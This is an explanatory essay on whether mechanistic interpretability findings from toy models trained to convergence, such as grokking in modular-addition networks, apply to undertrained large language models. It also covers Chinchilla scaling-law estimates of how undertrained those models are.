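# Do interpretability findings from toy models trained to convergence carry over to undertrained frontier models?

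## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through their internal computations. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights, and a large model has billions of them. An automatic training process adjusts these numbers until the network does its task well, so the designers know how the network was made but mostly do not know what algorithm it runs. Researchers in the field try to recover that algorithm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a safety motive for this work in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*: behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but they cannot verify that it lacks one.

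Much of the clearest interpretability evidence comes from toy models, small networks that researchers train on a simple, fully specified task so they can work out the whole mechanism. Researchers usually train these networks to convergence, the point where further training on the same data no longer appreciably changes the loss (the measure of error) or the mechanism. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are generally undertrained, meaning that their developers stop while more training would still lower the loss appreciably. Developers also use most of the training text only once or a few times. If these differences affect a network's internal mechanisms, some findings from toy models may not hold for the models people use.

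### How training works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

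Training repeats one operation, the gradient step. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move, and developers usually reduce it, or "decay" it, towards the end of a run. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. For example, each model in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, was trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 2.1 million tokens, about 300 billion tokens in all, and comes with 154 checkpoints (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024).

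Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A weight stays large only if the updates that reduce the loss keep restoring it, so the network tends towards solutions with small weights.

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers hold some examples back and measure the test loss on those. On a toy task, the two sets are easy to keep separate. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The training loss fell quickly, but the test loss stayed high until the network generalised after about 10,000 epochs, a delay known as grokking.

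Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, has no such explicit division. The model works through one large unlabelled corpus with little repetition, as Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. To look for grokking there, they had to create a split by sorting grammar test sentences according to whether the critical phrase appeared word for word in the training text.

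Small image classifiers and language models also converge differently. A small classifier trained for many epochs can saturate completely, as *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) observes, whereas a language model often sees far more data only once, and its loss levels off gradually. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on a recent open model, evaluated 54 checkpoints spread over 4.19 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 92% of the improvement came in the first 2.5 trillion tokens or so, and the final 1.7 trillion added 2.58 points. The score was still rising, though much more slowly, when that stage of training ended.

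### What researchers look for inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each position in the text a transformer keeps a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

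The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each copy information from some positions in the text to others. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Because every component only adds to the stream, researchers can study what each one contributed. The model's activations are the numbers computed in the stream and inside the components while the model runs.

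A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in activation space. If one direction stands for "this text is in French", the activation vector's component along that direction indicates how strongly the model represents that property.

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. Switching one on at strength 1 then also registers as −0.5 on each of the others. This interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

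A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo the overlap by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, with nearly all of the $\alpha_i$ equal to zero. Researchers hope that each dictionary direction $\phi_i$ matches one feature. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that predicts one chosen property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model.

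A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task. The usual example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on this sentence but overwrite the activations outside the circuit with those from a version in which Mary gives the drink. If the answer is still "Mary", the circuit is faithful to the model. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and it applies to SAE reconstructions as well as circuits. Tigges and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance on the task, starting with circuits that have at most 5% of the model's connections.

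### The worry, and three questions it contains

Nanda and colleagues wrote their addition network's algorithm as a trigonometric formula and checked it against the weights. No language model has been explained as completely. A review, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), describes current work as confined to toy models and small fragments of larger networks, and warns that findings from toy models may not apply directly to large ones.

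The universality hypothesis gave researchers a reason to expect that the findings would carry over. It holds that tasks have canonical solutions which different networks consistently arrive at. If it is true, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes, work on one small model may generalise directly to the larger models that researchers care about. But two networks heading for the same solution could still look quite different when their training stops. In the addition network, weight decay removed the memorising components only after the general algorithm had formed. Had Nanda and colleagues stopped training before then, they would have found the memorising components and the general algorithm mixed together in the same weights. A language model whose training stops early might contain the same mixture for many of its abilities.

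Whether it is in that condition is an empirical question. Barez and colleagues list dataset size, weight decay and the number of epochs among the differences between grokking experiments and pretraining, and conclude that no study has yet shown that the quantitative findings transfer directly. Sharkey and colleagues worry more about methods than findings, because a field that develops its techniques on toy models may end up with ones that fail in the settings that matter for safety. Together, these concerns raise three questions that experiments can address.

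- **Are circuits as clear?** Researchers can find the circuit for one task at several points in training and compare how many components it needs for the same faithfulness, and whether a person can still describe the algorithm.
- **Are features arranged the same way?** Here the things to measure are how much the feature directions overlap and whether they stay in place as training continues.
- **Do the tools work as well?** An SAE, a probe or a circuit-finding method might give accurate results on a network that has settled and misleading ones on a network that has not. Checking this requires some independent standard, such as a model whose mechanism is already known.

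The answers could easily differ. A circuit might work well in a half-trained model even if the SAE that researchers use to study it does not.

To claim that a circuit "carries over" from one model to another, we have to say in what respect the circuits in the two models correspond. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects: their function, their position within the network, when they develop during training, how they connect to other components, and the region of weight space they occupy. Trott then examined one very simple kind of attention head, which attends to the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia model with nine random seeds each (a seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data). The heads tended to appear at about the same time, around 1,000 steps or 2 billion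 tokens, but their position varied considerably.

### Why a toy and a frontier model cannot simply be compared

If a researcher finds a tidy circuit in the addition network and a messy one in a language model, training length is only one possible reason, because the models also differ in size, task, data, repetition and regularisation. The addition network has one layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream and only 12,769 possible input pairs. It was trained on roughly 3,800 of those pairs, each repeated 40,000 times, with weight decay that shrank every weight by a thousandth at each step. The Pythia models range from millions of parameters to 12 billion and were trained on natural text for about one epoch.

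"Trained longer" is an ambiguous description of the toy model. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set in every gradient step, so 40,000 epochs means 40,000 steps, under a third of what a Pythia model took. The toy model converged because a few thousand sums leave little to learn. The usual vocabulary also leaves out how long a model trained on its data, which is the difference at issue here. Trott defines a model instance as an architecture, a set of initial parameters and a dataset, so a network trained for 100 epochs and the same network trained for 40,000 would count as the same instance.

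The obvious remedy is to compare checkpoints from one training run, as Tigges and colleagues did with Pythia, because this keeps size, architecture and starting weights fixed. It also shows the order in which changes occur. If one change always precedes another, that is a clue to how they are related, as Trott notes in *How a model got its weights*. Most circuit research has not done this. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that it typically studies a single model, often at a single checkpoint, and so cannot show whether a circuit exists at other points in training.

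The learning rate complicates comparisons between checkpoints and finished models. Under the common cosine schedule, it falls along a curve whose end point the developers fix in advance, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to a finished short run. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie et al., 2025) compared a model trained on 40 billion tokens with a complete schedule to a checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run. On standard language benchmarks, they scored almost the same, at 49.4% and 49.1%. After identical fine-tuning on mathematics, the finished model solved 18.0% of the easiest test problems within sixteen attempts, while the mid-run checkpoint solved 9.4%. An interpretability researcher who found the mid-run model messier inside could not tell whether it needed more data or only a lower learning rate.

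The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way round this. The developers kept the learning rate constant in the main run. Whenever they wanted a finished model, they made a copy and decayed the learning rate only on the copy, while the main run continued. Researchers can fairly compare copies made at different points because each has finished its decay, provided that nothing else changes during the decay, but often something does. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, the training loss dropped at the start of the decay stage, but the developers had changed the data mix and doubled the context length at the same time, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the three effects from the loss curve.

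A cleaner design, though one that takes more compute, is to train separate models that differ only in how long they trained. Qi and colleagues trained more than a hundred models from scratch, each with a full schedule, on budgets from 20 tokens per parameter (roughly the compute-optimal ratio) up to 320 billion tokens. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses this design on a small scale to study model internals. Its main experiments used compute-optimal models, which might not have converged, so it repeated the analysis at two sizes with much longer training.

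In both designs, a difference between an early and a late model could come from more training steps or from more distinct text, because the two increase together in a single-epoch run. Only runs that vary the amount of repetition can separate their effects.

Any remaining difference also has to be larger than chance would produce. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs with different random initialisations can learn different features from the same model, and that SAEs give plausible-looking interpretations even of networks with random, untrained weights. We can therefore learn little about training length from a change between two checkpoints unless it exceeds the variation between seeds, and little about training at all from a tool that finds the same structure in an untrained network.

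These controls are practical only for fairly small models. Qi and colleagues stopped at 4 billion parameters, and Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search because it would have taken too much compute. A trend that holds at several small sizes is reasonable evidence about larger models, but applying it to a frontier model still requires extrapolating in size, and that extrapolation could be wrong.

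## What did toy models trained to convergence show, and why were they so clear?

Researchers have used toy models to study superposition and other topics, but interpretability's most complete explanation of a trained model comes from networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Later experiments on the same task suggest which features of the training made that explanation possible, and language-model training lacks several of them.

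### Generalising long after memorising

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on some of the entries in a table, and the network had to predict the rest. Each table gave the result of one operation, such as division modulo 97, for every pair of inputs. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the pattern of the entries.

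In their most extreme run, the network trained on half of the division table. It got almost all of the training entries right within 1,000 gradient steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to get almost all of the held-out entries right.

The length of the delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For a table of how rearrangements of five objects combine, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50% when the training set was 25–30% of the table. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out entries rose more nearly together.

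For a few operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues describe them as converged, but the networks had effectively just memorised their training data. They might have generalised later, since the experiments ran for at most 100,000 steps. A network's training accuracy can therefore make it look converged even if it contains no general algorithm.

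### How the addition network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside the network described earlier, which learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the possible sums. Its single layer has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The network takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, followed by an equals sign, and computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. Its prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

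The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation, and it does this in parallel at several frequencies. At frequency $k$, going from one number to the next is a turn of $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

1. The embedding (the table of vectors that the network uses for its input symbols) converts $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of two angles, $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

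$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $C = w_k c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

and add up the results for all the frequencies. A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the total is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

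Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Take 50 + 80, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 lands 22/113 of the way round the circle (after six full turns), and 80 lands 103/113 of the way round. The cosine and sine are 0.34 and 0.94 for the first, and 0.85 and −0.53 for the second. The identities give

$$0.34 \times 0.85 - 0.94 \times (-0.53) \approx 0.79, \qquad 0.94 \times 0.85 + 0.34 \times (-0.53) \approx 0.62.$$

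These are the cosine and sine of an angle 12/113 of the way round, which is where 17 sits at this frequency.

A single frequency isn't enough to identify the answer reliably, because some wrong answers land almost in the same place as the correct one. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 is 1/113 of a turn from the correct answer, 17, and scores 0.998 to 17's score of 1. The other frequencies separate the two. The table shows the scores for three candidates, with every frequency weighted equally for simplicity.

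| Candidate answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.6 |

The evidence that the network works this way is strong. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The output weights use ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed only those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

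They also tried the reverse, deleting everything from the logits except the components at the five key frequencies, and the loss fell by 70%. The parts of the network outside the explanation were therefore slightly hurting performance, so the researchers could safely ignore them.

### Three phases, and what an early stop would have left

Nanda and colleagues defined two measures, based on the finished network, to follow the circuit during training. The restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the key frequencies in the logits. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only those frequencies. Together, the two measures divide training into three phases.

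- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The training loss falls while the test loss stays high. The excluded loss falls too, so the network is getting its training sums right without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** The training and test losses barely change. But the excluded loss rises, which means that the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies even for sums it had memorised. The restricted loss starts to fall.
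- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The test loss drops suddenly. The weights shrink sharply and become concentrated in a few frequencies.

By epoch 9,000, the general circuit was largely in place, and the network could already generalise if everything but the five key frequencies was deleted. The full network still did badly on new sums, so if training had stopped then, anyone testing its behaviour would have concluded that it had only memorised.

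An interpretability researcher with only that checkpoint would have had a harder job than Nanda and colleagues did. Before cleanup, the embedding weights were spread over many more frequencies, and the five that mattered stood out less. The restricted loss would not have helped, because computing it requires knowing the key frequencies. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version of restricted loss that tries all 56 distinct frequencies in turn. A researcher could use it without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, but would still have to know to look for frequencies.

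The timing also varied by chance. Five networks that differed only in their random seed all finished memorising at about epoch 1,400, but they went through circuit formation and cleanup at different times. If training had stopped at the same epoch for all five, some could have finished cleanup and others not.

### Why the general circuit replaced the memorised one

Nanda and colleagues suspected weight decay, because the weights shrank as the general circuit took over. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory and tested its predictions. Weight decay acts roughly like an extra term in the loss:

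$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower the task loss by producing larger logits, which make its predictions more confident. But larger logits need larger weights, which increase the penalty, so training settles where the two effects balance.

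Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. When two circuits both solve the training examples, strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other can lower the total loss.

A memorising circuit has to store something about every example, so it should need larger weights as the dataset grows, whereas a general algorithm can handle more examples with the same weights. To test this on each kind of circuit separately, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that almost all of the logits came from the trigonometric algorithm. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm when the dataset was larger, but the networks using the trigonometric algorithm did not.

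If that is right, there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network which had already generalised would return to memorising if trained further on a small enough part of its data. They found this effect and called it "ungrokking". Accuracy on held-out sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the dataset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted. I find this more persuasive than an explanation fitted to grokking after the fact, because the theory predicted an effect nobody had reported. It also means that a converged network can replace its clean circuit with another mechanism if the training data change.

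Near the critical size, the two kinds of circuit are about equally efficient, and a network can end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums each. At least six finished with clear partial generalisation, and in one example test accuracy settled at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. A long plateau in the loss is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism has stopped changing.

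### Why the solution is made of sines and cosines

Efficiency explains why a general circuit beats a memorising one, but there are many correct ways to add. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why networks choose this one. Their answer uses the margin, which for a single example is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. The margin of a network $f$ on a dataset is its smallest margin over all the examples:

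$$h(\theta) = \min_{(x,y)} \Big( f_y(x) - \max_{y' \neq y} f_{y'}(x) \Big)$$

A network can increase its margin just by scaling up its weights, so margins should be compared at the same weight norm. The maximum-margin solution is the one with the largest margin for a given norm. This definition is close to Varma and colleagues' idea of efficiency, but precise enough to prove theorems about.

Morwani and colleagues proved their main result for a simplified network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs and whose dataset is the complete table of sums modulo a prime $p$. If the network has at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, then in every maximum-margin solution each neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ appears in at least one neuron. Other settings of the weights also get every sum right without this structure, but their margins are smaller.

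The first property matches what Nanda and colleagues saw, but the second implies 56 frequencies for $p = 113$, while their one-layer networks with weight decay used between two and five. Those networks differ from the simplified one in several ways (they have attention, a different activation function, stronger regularisation and usually an incomplete table), and it isn't clear which of these accounts for the gap. So the theorem helps explain why individual neurons are so clean, but not why so few frequencies are enough to describe the whole network.

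The theory is also only loosely linked to training length. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem that, as regularisation shrinks towards zero, the margin of the best possible solution to the regularised training problem approaches the maximum. The theorem puts no limit on how long training takes to reach that solution. In their experiments, each neuron started with its weights spread randomly over the frequencies and ended with nearly all of them in one, and the networks' margins approached the predicted maximum. Neither result is guaranteed for a network stopped partway through training.

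### What language-model training lacks

Both explanations describe what happens after a network has fitted its training data and can improve only by getting the same answers with smaller weights. The table compares the conditions that made the addition network so clear with those in language-model training that uses each text once.

| Condition | Addition network | One-pass language-model training |
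|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed dataset with many repeats | About 3,800 sums, 40,000 passes | Missing |
| Training loss close to zero | Yes | Missing, because most text has several plausible continuations |
| Pressure towards small weights | Strong weight decay | Usually present, but weaker |
| One task with one dominant general algorithm | Yes | Missing, because many skills share the same weights |

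The first difference may have the opposite effect from what one would expect. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, drawing new random examples at every step. There are ten billion possible pairs, so pairs almost never repeated. Training and test losses fell together, with no delay. When they restricted the same task to 700 examples, grokking appeared. They found the same pattern in two other toy tasks.

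A model that always trains on new examples gains little by memorising them, so it might have no memorised solution to clean up. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about undertrained models, that every ability is stuck at the equivalent of epoch 9,000. But it doesn't show that one-pass training produces clear circuits, because Nanda and colleagues reported loss curves for the runs on fresh data and did not analyse those networks' internals as they had the addition network's.

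Their other runs show that a network can learn a clear algorithm without grokking. One-layer networks trained on at least 60% of the sums generalised immediately and still learned the trigonometric algorithm. In most of them, a sum of cosines at the key frequencies explained more than 96% of the variance in the logits, although in one it explained only 64%. These networks were still trained on repeated data with strong weight decay, so we can't use them to infer what would happen without those conditions.

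The role of weight decay is more disputed. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, a network without regularisation memorised its sums and showed no sign of forming the general circuit. But Power and colleagues' division network generalised without weight decay, after its very long delay. Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay their theory's biggest limitation, and suggest that gradient descent without weight decay may also favour efficient circuits, but more weakly.

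In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a published conversation between the researchers Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry calls it a myth that modular addition requires explicit regularisation, and reports that well-designed networks often generalise without it. The learning rate and training algorithm mattered a great deal in these experiments. The size of the starting weights matters too. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to how the training and test losses depend on the weight norm. They produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. These results suggest that some pressure towards small weights matters, and that weight decay is one of several ways to apply it.

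The type of regularization can affect how clear a network's structure is, even when accuracy hardly changes. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. With half of the neurons switched off at each step, the networks reached over 99.95% accuracy on unseen sums, but their embedding weights were spread over many frequencies. On a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (fully concentrated), the dropout networks scored between 0.20 and 0.26, while comparable networks with weight decay scored between about 0.6 and 0.8. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks needed more training, and that dropout also makes a network store information redundantly. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first involves training length.

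The last row of the table is probably the hardest to overcome. Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on a gap between two groups of circuits, memorising ones that are quick to learn but inefficient and general ones that are slow to learn but efficient. They expect realistic models to contain many kinds of circuit with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Some might settle early while others are still forming. They also point out that efficiency is hard to define when no circuit gets the training data completely right.

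### Converged networks can still differ

Even when all the conditions hold, networks don't always reach the same solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two quite different algorithms among the networks with perfect accuracy. They call one the Clock, which is Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, and the other the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers around a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two inputs.

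On a clock face, for example, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line that joins 2 and 8, and so does the midpoint between 7 and 9. Both pairs add up to 4 on a twelve-hour clock. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

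This weakness appears in the logits. At frequency $k$, the two algorithms give

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on a circle. A Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not on another. Zhong and colleagues' example network was 32.8% accurate when they kept only one circle and 91.4% accurate when they kept three.

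Small changes in a network's design determined which algorithm it learned. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of its attention pattern a network could use, and found a sharp boundary between mostly Pizza networks and mostly Clock networks. Some networks appeared to run both algorithms at once.

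Many of the networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed Zhong and colleagues' test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The test was strict, so a few of the networks that failed it may have had nearly circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular algorithms for future work, so the well-known explanation of modular addition doesn't cover some networks that solved the task just as well as the ones it explains.

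*A Toy Model of Universality* reports a different kind of variation. It used groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two. Examples include addition modulo 113 and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The networks represented each element as a matrix, multiplied the matrices, and compared the product with each possible answer. The addition circuit is the special case in which the matrices are rotations. This method described the networks for all seven groups in the study.

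Each group has several sets of matrices that a network could use, and the choice depended partly on chance. Across 50 networks that learned the rearrangement task from different random seeds, the number of sets, the particular sets and the order in which the networks learned them all varied. The paper finds evidence for weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, but not for strong universality, in which they share the same specific features and circuits. In the addition task, the frequencies play the role of these sets, and they also differed across Nanda and colleagues' five seeds.

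We should therefore be careful about what we expect a toy model to predict. If the 14th frequency matters in one addition network, it may play no part in an otherwise identical network trained from a different seed, even though both have converged. If a language model's circuit differed in its details from a toy model's, that would not show that the language model is undertrained.

### Toy models as instruments

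Some arguments for toy models hold even if their circuits don't reappear in larger networks. Power and colleagues valued their tables because they could repeat experiments quickly on a single graphics processor, which made it convenient to test theories of generalisation. Varma and colleagues, for example, could train hundreds of networks, predict a new effect and check whether it occurred, which would be much harder with a large language model.

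Nanda and colleagues describe two ways small models could help even if nobody ever fully explains a large one. Researchers might understand a mechanism in a small model, then recognise parts of it in a larger one. They cite earlier work that relied on an analogy with smaller models to study how language models learn from examples in their input. Researchers could also use many small, well-understood models to develop measures that don't depend on the task, then apply those measures to large models.

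Toy models are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers know the right answer and can see a method's mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, once they had isolated each circle. The Pizza formula explained 99%. Without it, a researcher could have taken the Clock formula for a good but incomplete explanation. A wrong explanation can therefore score as high as 75%, and people who study language models usually have no second formula to compare it with.

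The features that make a toy model easy to check may also be why a method works on it. Nanda and colleagues analysed their network with Fourier transforms, which suit modular addition because the numbers go round in a circle. Nobody knows in advance the equivalent tool for most of what a language model does. Nanda and colleagues could also discard whatever their explanation didn't cover, since deleting it improved the network. In a language model, the unexplained remainder might contain rare exceptions or parts of other skills, so a method that treats it as noise could miss something important even if it worked very well on the addition network.

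Nanda and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their measures are specific to one task, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and they say it is unclear whether such methods will scale to large models. I think the objection is a good reason to distrust high scores on converged toy models, but a weaker reason to give up on toy models, because researchers can make the test harder. For example, the addition network's checkpoints from before epoch 9,400 contain a known circuit mixed with memorised answers. A method that could find the five key frequencies in one of those checkpoints, without using the finished network, would pass a test somewhat closer to the conditions in a language model. The test would still involve only one task and a few thousand examples.

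## Are frontier models undertrained?

Frontier models are almost certainly undertrained in the sense that more training on fresh text would lower their loss. But the remaining gap looks small. For two well-documented open models, published formulas put it between 0.02 and 0.08 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). Most recent open models have also trained on many times more text than the compute-optimal amount, so it is misleading to describe them all as networks whose training was stopped early.

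### Why stopping early made sense

Training a language model takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the size of the model means halving the number of tokens. The loss falls slowly late in a run, so the same compute often reaches a lower loss when it is spent on a larger model trained on fewer tokens.

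*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that developers should train very large models and stop "significantly short of convergence". It estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. The big models of the next two years fit this pattern. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on about 1.1 tokens per parameter.

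In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%.

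Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning rate schedule for every model, so they measured the results of shorter training before the learning rate had finished decaying. This made short training look less effective than it is.

The 20-to-1 ratio has since held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the published parameter counts for the 2022 models were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, but that the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

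Hoffmann and colleagues describe the models before Chinchilla as "significantly undertrained", meaning that they were trained on too few tokens for the compute used. Chinchilla was trained on the right number of tokens for its compute, but training it longer would still have lowered its loss.

### How much loss is left

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for a model's final loss:

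$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can do better than this.
- $A/N^a$ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. It would remain even after unlimited training.
- $B/D^b$ is the extra loss that comes from limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute it to the model not having converged, because it takes a finite number of steps on a sample of text.

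The last term therefore estimates how much loss unlimited fresh text would remove, so we can use it to measure how undertrained a model is.

The formula also shows that compute-optimal training never aims at convergence. To find the best split, we minimise $L$ while holding $ND$ fixed, which gives

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b}.$$

In the scaling law for loss, the exponents on model size and training data are nearly equal, so the size and data terms are also nearly equal for a compute-optimal model. Such a model could therefore gain about as much from unlimited data as from unlimited size.

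The published constants needed to estimate this are unreliable. Hoffmann and colleagues give $B = 410.7$ and $b = 0.28$, which puts Chinchilla's data term at $410.7/(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28} \approx 0.16$ nats. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the coloured dots in a published figure and refitted the formula. They found that rounding $b$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. They also found that the original fitting program had stopped before converging, which one of the original study's lead authors later confirmed.

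The corrected constants are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $a = 0.348$ and $b = 0.366$. They imply an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with how Chinchilla was trained, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The corrected constants also cut the data term by more than half.

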